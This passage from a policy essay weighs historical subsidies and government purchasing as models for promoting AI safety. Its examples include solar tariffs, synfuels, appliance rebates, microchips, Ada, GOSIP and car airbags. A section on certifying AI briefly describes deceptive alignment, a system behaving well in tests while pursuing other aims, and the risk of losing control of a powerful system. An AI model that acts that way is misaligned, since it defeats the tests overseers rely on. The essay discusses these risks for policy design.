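| 4,000 | 64.00 | 81.00 |
| 8,000 | 51.20 | 72.90 |

At a learning rate of 20%, three doublings of cumulative production nearly halve the cost. If buyers will pay only 51.20 for a panel, a subsidy has to cover the difference on the 7,000 panels that follow the first thousand. The subsidy comes to about 98,000, a little over a fifth of what those panels cost to make, and later panels sell without it. At a learning rate of 10%, the makers would have to produce about 82,000 panels to reach the same price, and the subsidy would be about seven times as large. A government that overestimates the learning rate can therefore spend much more than it planned.

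The formula also doesn't prove that higher volume causes costs to fall. Research and cheaper materials lower costs too, and the same pattern appears when lower prices increase sales.

### Solar power

Solar panels are the favourite example of a subsidy that worked. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019), which draws on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries, describes how different countries advanced the technology in turn. An American corporate laboratory made a breakthrough in 1954 that led to a commercial device. The American government paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s, and Japanese electronics companies found small markets for them in the 1980s. In 1994 Japan launched the first major subsidy for rooftop panels, with a rebate that shrank on a schedule. By the time Germany began spending heavily, the technology had been in development for nearly half a century.

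Germany used a feed-in tariff, which let owners of solar panels sell their electricity under long-term contracts at a guaranteed price above the retail price. Germany adopted the policy in the early 1990s and raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004, according to MacroPolo (2021), and other European countries copied it. Nemet credits the 2000 law with quadrupling the market for panels. The tariff was a form of pull funding, since it paid only for electricity that the panels delivered.

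German engineers developed equipment that automated panel manufacturing. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all trained in Australia, then built factories that could each produce a gigawatt of panels a year, about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor. From 2013 China was also the largest market. Law in Action's *How Germany and China Saved the World from Fossil Fuels* reports that the world market grew 30-fold between 2004 and 2010, and that by 2012 a panel cost a sixth of its 2004 price. Hacker's *How solar energy became cheap*, a summary of Nemet's book, says solar power fell from $300,000 per megawatt-hour in 1957 to as little as $17 in sunny places.

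German households and businesses paid for the tariff through a surcharge on their electricity bills. Law in Action puts the subsidy at more than €200 billion by 2012, or about €2,500 for every resident. That is implausibly high for money already paid, because the contracts ran for twenty years and most of the panels were new, so the figure may include payments promised for later years. People in rented flats paid the surcharge while the tariff went to people who owned their roofs, and much of the benefit went abroad. Project Syndicate's *The Birth of a Power Source*, which defends the policy, repeats the critics' complaint that Germany had bought "100,000 expensive jobs" and panels, many of them Chinese, for a country with little sun.

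Its answer is that cheap solar power would have taken far longer to arrive without Germany. Nemet broadly agrees, and said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright future for clean electricity* that German demand "catalyzed the learning curve". But he writes that years of work on solar costs had produced no "dispositive answer" about the causes.

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to explain the fall in solar panel costs by breaking the cost of a panel into its components and calculating how much each contributed. According to MIT News, they found that policies that expanded the market played a "critical role". The largest factor within the panel itself was efficiency, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity. Efficiency gains come from laboratories as well as factories,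 so research funding also deserves some of the credit.

A rough calculation also suggests that growth in volume explains only part of the fall in price. A 30-fold increase is about five doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, five doublings bring the cost down to a third, while a fall to a sixth takes eight doublings, or about 260-fold growth. The comparison is loose because the 30-fold figure counts yearly sales, not total output, and stops two years before the price data do, but the gap is wide enough to need another explanation. *Renewable Futures and Industrial Legacies* points to trade, since manufacturers reached large scale only after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and production moved quickly to Asia.

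A less flattering explanation is that Chinese subsidies led companies to build too many factories and then sell panels very cheaply to survive. Such a price war lowers prices without making panels cheaper to produce. ITIF (2020), a report from a Washington think tank, blames Chinese subsidies and excessive competition for the collapse of panel manufacturing elsewhere, and argues that they may have slowed innovation. Silicon panels had dominated the market for decades, and a feed-in tariff that pays the same for every kilowatt-hour favours the technology that is already cheapest. The report's proposals include higher feed-in tariffs for alternative designs.

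There is fairly strong evidence that the tariff led people to buy solar panels sooner, since few would have bought so many in cloudy Germany without it. But the evidence isn't good enough to calculate precisely how much of the fall in panel prices the German subsidies caused.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

In 1980, twenty years before the German law, the United States tried to create a synthetic fuel industry. Oil prices had risen sharply twice in six years, and Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make substitutes for oil and gas from coal and shale. President Carter's administration had proposed spending more than $100 billion over a decade, according to Joskow and Pindyck's *Synthetic Fuels*. Congress allotted $88 billion, with slightly less than $20 billion available immediately. It also set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a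 day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

*Whither Synfuels*, in Resources, lists the corporation's preferred tools as price guarantees and purchase agreements, followed by loan guarantees and direct loans. Under a price guarantee, the government pays the difference if the market price falls below an agreed level. Such a guarantee resembles the German tariff, so the choice of tool cannot explain why one programme succeeded and the other failed.

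In Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, the economist Hans Landsberg calls the first target "wholly unrealistic". It required ten plants, each making 50,000 barrels a day with untested technology and costing $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Nobody built a plant of that size. Resources' *Synfuels* (1983) reports that only two major plants were under construction at the start of 1983, both begun with government help before the corporation existed. Together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the 1987 target.

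The subsidy depended on a forecast about the price of oil, a competing product, and the forecast was wrong. Oil prices had begun to soften in the middle of 1982, and companies cancelled their projects. In the invented panel example, this is like the price buyers will pay falling from 51.20 to 30. At a learning rate of 20%, the makers would then need to produce about 42,000 panels, instead of 8,000, before they could sell without a subsidy.

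A few projects went ahead. Cool Water, a Californian plant that turned coal into gas to generate electricity, started in 1984 with a $120 million price guarantee and ran well. Unocal's shale oil plant in Colorado had a $400 million guarantee but could not overcome technical problems. Great Plains, a coal gas plant in North Dakota, reached commercial production, but its owners abandoned it in 1985 and left the Department of Energy responsible for a $1.5 billion loan guarantee. Landsberg points out that price guarantees cost the government nothing until a plant produces fuel, so the financial losses came only from loans and loan guarantees. Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984 and closed it in April 1986. Weidenbaum's *A New Technology Policy for the United States?* attacks such programmes but puts the waste at $3 billion, a small fraction of the $88 billion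 usually quoted.

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) is the best-known analysis of what went wrong with such subsidies. It covers six federal programmes, including synthetic fuels and solar panels, and Weidenbaum quotes its verdict that the fuel programme "had a quality of madness". In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, an interview with the journalist Anne Michaud, Cohen says that a programme can succeed without producing a commercial product, because the money also buys information about whether something will work. In her view, a programme fails when officials continue it despite bad results, as they did in four of the six. She attributes this to politics, because big construction projects spread contracts across many congressional districts, unlike small experiments.

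Landsberg's account fits hers. He argues that Congress should have funded plants mainly to learn from them, but it set a production target and kept it until late 1984, more than two years after prices began to fall. He adds that the corporation's managers thought like investment bankers, screening applicants for creditworthiness instead of asking what could be learned from each plant.

The size of the plants also made learning harder. A solar panel manufacturer can change its process and see the results in the next batch, but a company that spends $4 billion on one plant may wait years to try again. Nemet lists small, repeatable units among the features that helped solar power, and warns that many technologies lack them.

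*What Should the Government Do to Encourage Technical Change in the Energy Sector?* (Deutch, 2005) treats the corporation as an interesting model for managing demonstrations, unlike critics who blame its structure. It finds that the Department of Energy did better at research than at demonstrating technologies to industry. In a later paper for Brookings (2016), Deutch says the worst flaw in American policy is that nobody has agreed what demonstrations are for. Officials want one project to create jobs, cut oil imports and reduce emissions at once.

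Cohen was less sure about solar panels in 1991, calling the programme a technical success but seeing no "huge industry". Thirty years later, solar was among the cheapest sources of electricity in the world. Her judgement was reasonable at the time, which is a reason to be careful about judging a subsidy after only ten or fifteen years.

### Solyndra

Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels, became a symbol of government waste when it went bankrupt in 2011 with a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. Its panels did not need the refined silicon that ordinary panels use, which was an advantage while silicon was expensive. The fall in silicon and panel prices that made solar power a success removed this advantage and helped to bankrupt the company.

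One bankruptcy is weak evidence about a whole lending programme. The Department of Energy also lent $465 million to the car maker Tesla, which repaid it early, in 2013. A fair judgement would count the losses, the interest and any useful technology from all the loans. A low default rate wouldn't prove success either, because the government may have chosen companies that a bank would have financed anyway. Cohen's test also applies to individual loans, and Solyndra looks worse on it because the department restructured the loan in early 2011, when the company was already short of cash, and still lost most of the money.

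### Rebates for efficient appliances

Subsidies for buyers are the precedent for Arbel's proposed credit for users of certified AI. The best evidence on them comes from a 2009 American programme that gave the states about $300 million for rebates on efficient appliances. Products qualified if they carried the government's Energy Star label for beating the minimum efficiency standard. Rebates averaged 12% to 15% of the price of a refrigerator, washing machine or dishwasher.

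Houde and Aldy (2017), in *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, used sales records from a large national retailer. Because states started their programmes at different times and offered different amounts, Houde and Aldy could compare sales in states with and without a rebate in the same week. They found that about 70% of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought a qualifying appliance during the same period anyway, and another 15% to 20% only shifted their purchase by a few weeks. When measured from three months before the rebates to three months after, the effects on sales and efficiency disappeared.

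Of the people who claimed a refrigerator rebate, 92% would have bought a model labelled as efficient around that time anyway. The average rebate was $128, so each additional efficient refrigerator cost the government about $1,600, more than the average price of the refrigerator.

Even the people who switched saved less energy than the label implied. The label allows large refrigerators to use more electricity than small ones, and buyers who switched chose models about 8% larger than the unlabelled ones. The government spent $1.10 for each kilowatt-hour saved by refrigerators, $0.46 for dishwashers and $0.21 for washing machines. Electricity companies spent about $0.06 per kilowatt-hour saved through their efficiency programmes.

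Consultants hired by the Department of Energy estimated that each refrigerator rebate saved 116 kilowatt-hours a year. Houde and Aldy put the saving at about 2 kilowatt-hours, and could not reproduce the consultants' figure even by assuming that every claimant had changed their behaviour.

*Free Riding, Upsizing, and Energy Efficiency Incentives in Maryland Homes* (Alberini, Gans and Towe, 2016) found a similar problem with heat pumps, which use electricity to heat and cool a house. Households that replaced an old heat pump without a subsidy cut their electricity use by about 16%. Those that received a subsidy cut it little or not at all, and those with larger subsidies saved less. Households that seek out a subsidy may differ from those that don't, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that buying the efficient product means using less energy.

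In Arbel's defence, neither study measures the effect he cares about most, the redesign of foreign products. Houde and Aldy say that their cost estimates leave out changes in what manufacturers offer, and a rebate that lasted 26 weeks on average gave companies little reason to design a new refrigerator. A permanent credit might do more. But manufacturers also had to meet compulsory American efficiency standards, so Arbel cannot credit the redesigns to tax advantages alone, and the standards may explain much of the success he cites.

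### A credit for users of certified AI

Arbel would apply his 10% credit to each token a customer buys from a certified provider. Tokens are the fragments of text that a system reads and writes, and many providers charge by the token. He wants the certificate to cover resistance to malicious inputs, safeguards against autonomous misuse, and how well outsiders can interpret the system's reasoning. It would also cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests while pursuing other aims.

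Arbel does not name a certifier. A government body would need access to the most capable systems before release and staff who can test them. A private auditor paid by the developer would have a reason to please its client. Either would struggle to detect deceptive alignment, because a system with this fault would pass an ordinary test. A refrigerator stays the same after the sale, but developers revise AI systems repeatedly, so a certificate would have to specify which version it covers and what changes would void it. Arbel's proposal to start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year is sensible, but the early certificates would show only that a system had met those first requirements.

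The share of windfall depends on how strict the certifier is. Suppose customers spend 100 on AI, 80 of it on systems that already qualify, and a 10% credit persuades them to move a quarter of the other 20 to qualifying systems. The government pays 8.5 to shift 5 of spending, and about 94% of the money is windfall. If a stricter certificate meant that only 20 of the 100 already qualified, and the credit moved a twentieth of the remaining 80, the government would pay 2.4 to shift 4. Most of that would still be windfall, but each unit of shifted spending would cost about a third as much.

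These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how AI customers respond to such a credit. A 10% discount is slightly smaller than the appliance rebates that left about 90% of claimants' choices unchanged. The response could be larger for AI because some businesses can switch providers more easily than a family can replace a refrigerator. People who use free chatbots would get nothing, since the credit is a percentage of what they pay.

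However, the credit's main effect might be on developers. By qualifying, a developer with $10 billion of American sales could offer its customers a discount worth $1 billion a year without cutting its own price. That is a hundred times the research credit in Haykel's example, and large enough to get a chief executive's attention. It would also give the company a reason to spend heavily on lobbying for a certificate that is easy to get.

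A discount on AI also encourages people to use more of it. Buyers of efficient refrigerators chose bigger ones, and a company with cheaper tokens might give more work to AI. If the credit raised total use by 15%, certified systems would have to cause at least 13% less harm per use than the systems they replaced to keep total harm from rising. The extra revenue would also help developers build more capable systems. A government could avoid this by charging a fee on uncertified systems and using the money to fund the discount, so that the average price stayed about the same. But the fee would tax AI companies' products, and Arbel designed his package to avoid that kind of burden.

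Some dangers don't depend on the number of users. A developer might lose control of a powerful system, or a thief might steal it, before anyone has paid to use it. A certificate could require safeguards against both, but only if it covered how the company operates as well as the product it sells.

### Does safety have a learning curve?

Subsidising volume makes most sense when a product gets better or cheaper as more of it is made. Tokens may well get cheaper as companies produce more of them, but that is a learning curve for AI in general, and safety will not necessarily improve at the same rate.

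Some safety work does resemble manufacturing. A team that has tested twenty systems for dangerous behaviour should be able to test the next one faster, using software and procedures it already has. Widespread use also exposes faults that developers can fix, if the faults are common enough to notice and mild enough to survive, but developers learn much less from it about a catastrophe that has never happened.

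Experience in AI safety may also lose its value faster than experience in making solar panels. Sunlight is the same today as it was in 1957, whereas a more capable AI system may fail in ways that earlier systems could not, and attackers change their methods in response to defences. There is no published learning rate for AI safety to compare with the 20% in the table, and it isn't obvious what the unit of output would be.

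A government that wanted to use a learning curve could pay a fixed sum for each independent test of a new system, since completed tests would be easier to count than safety would be to measure. It could then track whether the cost of a test of the same quality fell. The subsidy would support the activity that needs practice, and would cost far less than a discount on every token. It would need a rule against counting trivial tests, since a company could otherwise collect the payment many times by running the same easy test.

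## Government as the first large customer: microchips, and later computing standards

A government can buy a new product itself instead of paying others to buy it. This may cost little extra if the government needs the product anyway. The best-known case is the microchip, or integrated circuit, which American missile and space programmes bought in quantity before private customers trusted it. The US government later tried to use its purchases to influence which programming languages and computer networks people used, but private buyers mostly ignored these efforts.

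### What an early order does

The first version of a new component is usually expensive and unreliable, and ordinary customers have little reason to try it while the old one works. A large government order at a high initial price repays some of the manufacturer's investment, and costs fall as the manufacturer gains experience from producing in volume, as happened with solar panels. The government's engineers also find faults and report them to the manufacturer. A big public programme shows investors and rival firms that somebody will pay for results.

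The American armed forces of the 1950s had good reason to pay for better electronics. A 1952 study cited in Slomovic's RAND paper *Anteing Up* (1988) found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors, the small solid switches that replaced tubes, were lighter and used less power. In the mid-to-late 1950s, the armed forces paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did. Part of that premium paid for stricter specifications, so not all of it was a subsidy.

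Military demand was also a major reason manufacturers switched from germanium to silicon transistors. Early transistors used germanium, which worked over a narrower range of temperatures than the armed forces needed. Silicon later proved much better suited to integrated circuits, and its production overtook germanium's in 1966. The armed forces had only wanted electronics that could withstand heat, so later buyers benefited partly by luck.

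### Minuteman and Apollo

By 1960 a single transistor was quite reliable, but a missile or computer contained so many parts that something often failed, frequently at the connections between them. An integrated circuit puts many components and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a version that factories could mass-produce.

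Private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series computers. But in 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. That autumn Texas Instruments won a contract to develop and produce 13 custom circuits for the missile, according to the Computer History Museum. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of integrated circuits.

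The table gives Slomovic's figures in millions of dollars, which come from the economist John Tilton. The last column is total sales minus government sales. Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years.

| Year | Total chip sales | Sales to the US government | Government's share | Sales to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
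| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's share of total sales fell every year even though it kept buying more. The exact shares are uncertain. *Integrated Circuit Industry* (Electronics World, 1965) puts the military share at about 65% for 1964, and *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reproduces another series with a government share of 55% for 1965. By either figure, the government was still the largest customer in those years.

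Prices were falling at the same time. Electronics World projected that the average price of a chip would drop from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. Mowery cites Tilton's finding that each doubling of total output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20% to 30%. If each doubling cut the price by 25%, a fall from $20 to $1 would take about ten doublings, or more than a thousandfold growth in total output.

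The early doublings are cheap enough for one customer to finance because output is so small. In 1962 the government could buy the whole industry's output for $4 million. It spent about $400 million on chips over the seven years in the table, and it got guidance systems for missiles and spacecraft in return. Mowery argues that this volume reduced costs enough to create strong commercial demand.

### Testing and second suppliers

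Military buyers set detailed requirements for heat, radiation and failure rates, and manufacturers had to show that their chips met them. One common method is burn-in, which means running new parts for a time so that weak ones fail before they are installed in a missile. Such testing raises the price and, by itself, only removes bad parts from a shipment. The larger gain comes when engineers trace a failure to a step in the manufacturing process and correct it, because this improves every later chip, including those for civilian customers. Slomovic lists the unusually detailed feedback from military users among the main benefits of these purchases. However, the effect of the purchases is hard to separate from ordinary progress in manufacturing, since computer makers wanted reliable chips too.

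The armed forces also worried that a missile programme would stall if its only supplier had production problems or went out of business. They therefore required each supplier to arrange a second source, another American company that could make an identical chip. This required firms to exchange designs and explain enough of their production methods for the chips to match. Companies accepted this because a small newcomer could reassure customers by having an established firm make its product too. The rule spread knowledge that companies would normally have kept to themselves, and such secrecy is also a problem for safety research.

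### What purchasing did, and what research contracts did

The armed forces also paid for research on smaller electronics, mostly on the wrong designs. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mainly at RCA, on a system of tiny modules. The Navy worked on thin-film circuits, while the Air Force pursued an approach it called "molecular electronics". The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programmes. Kilby developed it without government money, although he knew the armed forces were interested. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract only after he had shown that it worked.

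The transistor has a similar history. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it because AT&T needed better switches and amplifiers. Bell told the armed forces about it only a week before the public announcement, because it feared they would classify it. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that concluded that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

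Purchasing still gave inventors a reason to work on the problem. The prospect of large contracts, which Mowery compares to a prize, led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in meeting military requirements. With this pull funding, the government did not have to guess which design would win.

Research contracts were more useful after the invention, when companies had to learn to manufacture it. In 1956 the Army committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms. The Army paid for the engineering, and the firms paid for the equipment and factory space.

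The two kinds of contract also went to different companies. New firms received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959 but made 63% of the industry's sales that year. Those sales include purchases by private customers as well as the military, but the American armed forces were willing to place large orders with companies that had hardly ever supplied them. European defence ministries gave most of their contracts to established suppliers, and more of their research money went to government and university laboratories. Europe's chip industry did less well, which fits the view that orders to newcomers mattered. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the United States also spent far more overall.

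Even within the United States, government purchasing was only one reason the chip industry grew. An antitrust settlement in 1956 led AT&T to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates, which made it much easier to start a chip company. Some of the sales in the table would also have happened eventually without the government. Texas Instruments built an early small computer to demonstrate the circuits, and by 1965 computer makers accounted for 35% of sales in the series that Mowery reproduces. The government probably brought the commercial market forward by some years, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

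### Why chip makers turned to civilian buyers

Civilian customers soon offered a larger market with fewer demands. A military chip had to work over a wider range of temperatures and withstand more radiation. The supplier had to keep making it for as long as the weapon that used it stayed in service, often long after commercial customers had moved on to better chips. The size of military orders was also hard to predict. The government's share of all American semiconductor sales, including transistors, fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977.

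By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind civilian ones. Around 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten. Slomovic, writing while the programme was still running, reports that it had met its first technical goals but that managers of weapons projects were reluctant to use the new chips. Mowery later concluded that the programme failed to meet its objectives because commercial customers by then dominated the market.

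Security rules made the programme less attractive to companies. The department restricted commercial use of the results so that the Soviet Union could not copy them, while the companies wanted to use the results in products for the much bigger civilian market. Intel refused from the start to take part and developed advanced chips with its own money. Twenty years earlier, the government had been the chip companies' main customer, and a company could hardly have turned it down.

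### The Ada mandate

The Defense Department had a similar problem with software. In the 1970s its programmers were using an estimated 450 programming languages and dialects, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Sometimes only the original contractor could maintain a system. The department decided to replace these languages with a new one, Ada, and consulted many of the world's experts on its design. It hoped commercial programmers would adopt Ada too, so that the department could draw on their tools and skills.

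In 1983 the department required Ada for all new mission-critical software, unless a project obtained a waiver to use another approved language. Contractors were slow to change, partly because the programs that translate Ada into machine instructions were still immature. In 1987 the department extended the rule to most of the software it bought or wrote. Off-the-shelf products and software that a contractor maintained were exempt, and older systems could keep their existing languages unless a redesign changed more than a third of the code. Any other project that wanted to avoid Ada needed a waiver from a very senior official, and had to show that another approved language would cost less over the life of the system.

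Most projects that should have asked for a waiver apparently never did. The Council learned of only 31 waivers between 1992 and its study, although officials granted most requests. In 1994 Ada made up only a third of the department's mission-critical code in general-purpose languages of its type, while C, which was never on the approved list, made up 22%. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the rule, but the Council concluded that many projects had simply ignored or manipulated the waiver policy. Other managers used Ada even where it wasted money, because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them. If every project that needed a waiver had requested one, the officials could not have judged the technical merits of all the requests.

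Outside defence, Ada was used mainly in fields with similar needs, such as commercial aviation and medical instruments. By one estimate, it accounted for 2% of all American software applications. The Council also counted job advertisements in two newspapers and found that fewer than 3% of the references to programming languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and its successor C++.

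The Council gives several reasons. The first Ada translation programs arrived years late and were slow, unreliable and expensive, and many organisations that tried them in the mid-1980s never tried them again. Export controls and the military publicity put off universities, so few graduates knew the language. Programmers who wanted a civilian career had good reason to learn a different language. Meanwhile, the commercial software market grew so fast that the Defense Department's share of it shrank, even though the department needed as much software as before.

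For weapons and other combat systems, where there was little commercial software to buy, the Council judged that Ada produced better software at a lower lifetime cost. It admitted that this judgement rested on incomplete data, anecdotes and expert opinion, and two of the firms represented on its committee sold Ada products. It advised the department to keep the Ada requirement for combat software and drop it elsewhere. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year supporting the language or else abandon the requirement altogether.

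The department went further in April 1997. *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), a memo from the assistant secretary responsible for computing, ended the waivers and told projects to choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one candidate. Keller reports in a trade magazine that even a vice president at Rational Software, which sold Ada tools, thought ending the requirement could reduce engineers' hostility to the language.

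### GOSIP and the internet

Computers on a network need shared rules, called protocols, for exchanging data. In the 1980s two families of protocols competed to connect machines from different manufacturers. International standards bodies were developing one, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The other, TCP/IP, came out of research that the Defense Department funded, and today's internet runs on it.

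The American government chose OSI. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies buying network equipment had to specify the OSI protocols listed in the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. In its second version, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) lists among its aims lower costs through more competition between suppliers, and the development of commercial OSI products. The government was therefore trying to create a market as well as standardize its own networks.

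The head of an agency could waive the rule if it would harm the agency's work or impose a large cost that savings across government did not offset. A bigger gap was that agencies could also keep buying other network products "for the indefinite future". An agency could comply by buying OSI equipment and then run its network on TCP/IP, and many seem to have done so. Tech Monitor reported that unnamed observers believed most OSI technology bought under government requirements was never unwrapped. This is hearsay, but the government's own decisions were soon consistent with it.

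NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to reconsider the policy, and in 1994 the panel recommended recognising both families of protocols. NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* summarise the 81 comments on its draft. American organisations favoured the recommendations by two to one, foreign ones opposed them by three to one, and most standards organisations objected strongly. The slides also describe the draft's supporters as "real users and real vendors", which is a partisan label. In May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement and let agencies buy products based on internet standards.

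The main reason for the failure was timing. An industry report, *The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), noted that TCP/IP already had proven products and many users, especially inside the government. NIST's 1991 document said only that OSI products "are or soon will be available", eight months after the rule had taken effect. A network is more useful when more people are on it, so an agency that switched early would have given up working connections for products that might not yet be available.

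### When a buyer can shape a product

These cases suggest that a government can shape a product through its purchases when it makes up a large part of early demand, wants roughly what later buyers will want, and can judge quality. The chip programmes met all three conditions. The government was almost the only customer at first, computer makers also wanted small and reliable circuits, and military engineers could test a chip against a clear specification.

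The Defense Department had a much weaker position when it extended the Ada rule in 1987. It bought a lot of software, but the commercial market was growing much faster, and many commercial customers cared more about cheap tools and rapid development than about the reliability weapons need. GOSIP came even later relative to its market, since agencies and universities had been building TCP/IP networks for years. The government's share of each market fits its success with microchips and its failure with Ada and GOSIP, but may not fully explain them.

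The history of Ada gives this idea some support, because the same rule worked better in combat software, where the department was nearly the only customer, than in office software, where it was one of many. But the department also knew more about combat software, and Ada suited that work better. Even in combat software, contractors wrote a good deal of code in C. Being the main customer did not help when officials could not tell which projects deserved a waiver and hardly anybody checked.

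The government's small share of the market explains even less about GOSIP, because it cannot explain why the government's own staff preferred TCP/IP to OSI. If the federal government had bought 90% of the world's network equipment in 1990, manufacturers would certainly have made more OSI products, and perhaps better ones in time. But OSI was less mature than TCP/IP, agencies already had TCP/IP networks that worked, and the rule still would not have required them to use the OSI products they bought.

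The government's share of the market mostly determines whether manufacturers will change a product to suit it, while the product's quality and the need for it determine whether the government's own staff will use it. The Air Force had to use the chips it bought for Minuteman because the missile would not fly without them, and the people who specified the chips faced the consequences if they failed. The officials who wrote the GOSIP rule did not have to run most of the networks it applied to, and an agency that bought equipment just to satisfy the rule had no particular reason to complain if the equipment was poor.

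The share of a market that gives a buyer control also varies. The government bought only 38% of American semiconductors in 1955, when military demand was helping to move the industry towards silicon. Demand had this effect because the armed forces wanted a specific improvement, would pay extra for it, and found a company that could sell the result to other customers. The same share would probably achieve much less in an industry whose other customers wanted something incompatible.

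For AI safety, government purchasing should therefore work best on qualities that private customers also want, such as reliability, and that officials can test. It will be weaker for protections that mainly benefit third parties, because a developer could include them only in a separate government version. A company that earns little of its revenue from government could also refuse the conditions, as Intel did.

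## Safety requirements in purchasing contracts: cars and computer security

When a government buys a product that is also sold to the public, it can require a safety feature in the contract and hope that the manufacturer will then add it to everything it sells. American agencies tried this with cars starting in 1964 and with computers starting in 1983. Both cases are closer to AI safety than the microchip case is, because the government was asking for protection rather than performance and was a small customer in a large commercial market.

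### Standards for government cars

In August 1964, when hardly any federal safety rules applied to private cars, Congress passed *Public Law 88-515*, which required the government's own passenger vehicles to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, had to choose the safety devices and publish standards for them. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2000), the law barred the government from buying any new vehicle without the "reasonable passenger safety devices" that GSA required.

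GSA's purchasing arm issued the first version, the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), on 30 June 1965. It took effect one year and 90 days later, on 28 September 1966. The U.S. Code's *Commercial standards for passenger safety devices* (2002) requires the same notice for later changes. The delay gave carmakers, who bring out new models once a year, time to redesign. The devices included seat belt anchorages, padded dashboards, steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash, and brakes with a backup circuit. Engineers already knew how to make all of them, and an inspector could check that a car had them.

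The government was a small customer for carmakers. Even in the 1980s, GSA bought only about 50,000 vehicles a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), while Americans bought more than ten million new cars. The government's share of the car market was therefore less than half a percent, compared with 38% of the semiconductor market in 1955. But a steering column is part of a car's basic design, so a factory that has to make a safer one for the government saves little by making a worse one for everybody else. Carmakers could also see that Congress might soon apply similar rules to private cars.

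On 9 September 1966, 19 days before GSA's standard took effect, Congress required safety standards for all new vehicles. *Public Law 89-563* (1966) told the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first ones by the end of January 1967 and to base them on existing standards. The first federal rules drew on GSA's. The purchasing rule was in force on its own for only about 15 months, until the general rules began to apply in January 1968. That was too short to show whether it would have changed private cars by itself. But it gave officials a set of technical requirements that carmakers had already been studying for over a year, which made it much easier to write rules for all cars in under five months.

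GSA soon had trouble buying cars. Walberg (1968), in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet*, describes a Senate hearing on the cost of safety equipment at which GSA's purchasing commissioner complained about a law that capped the wholesale price of a government sedan at $1,500. Prices had risen, few carmakers were bidding, and GSA was considering compact cars, possibly including foreign ones for the first time. Congress had told GSA to demand more from a car without letting it pay more, and carmakers with millions of private customers had little need to bid.

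### The airbag fleets

Airbags were a harder case, because few drivers had experience of them and most carmakers did not want to fit them. In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a rule that would have required automatic crash protection in new cars, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the revocation was unlawful. During the dispute, GSA asked carmakers to bid for cars with driver airbags, and only Ford submitted a bid.

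The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, paid for the airbags. *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review that Congress requested from its audit office, the GAO, found that NHTSA could treat the purchase as research and could encourage other fleet owners to order airbags. When the first of 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans arrived in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Dole said in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985) that she hoped the programme would lead manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted to buy one. Several key components of the Tempo airbag came from an earlier experimental programme, in 1981, according to the technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*.

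The fleets were also a test, which NHTSA describes as meant to show that airbags would protect people without significant operational problems. The cars included the 5,000 Tempos, another 1,500 that GSA bought later, 300 at the Defense Department, and 539 state police cars retrofitted with airbags. NHTSA counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated and knew of none in which an airbag failed to inflate. Two airbags inflated without a crash, and neither injured anybody.

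If one airbag in 56 had been faulty, a run of 167 successes would have happened only about one time in twenty. The record is therefore good evidence that the airbags were not grossly unreliable, which mattered because people feared they would fail or go off at random. But it does not show how many lives they saved, which would require comparing injuries in these cars with those in similar cars without airbags.

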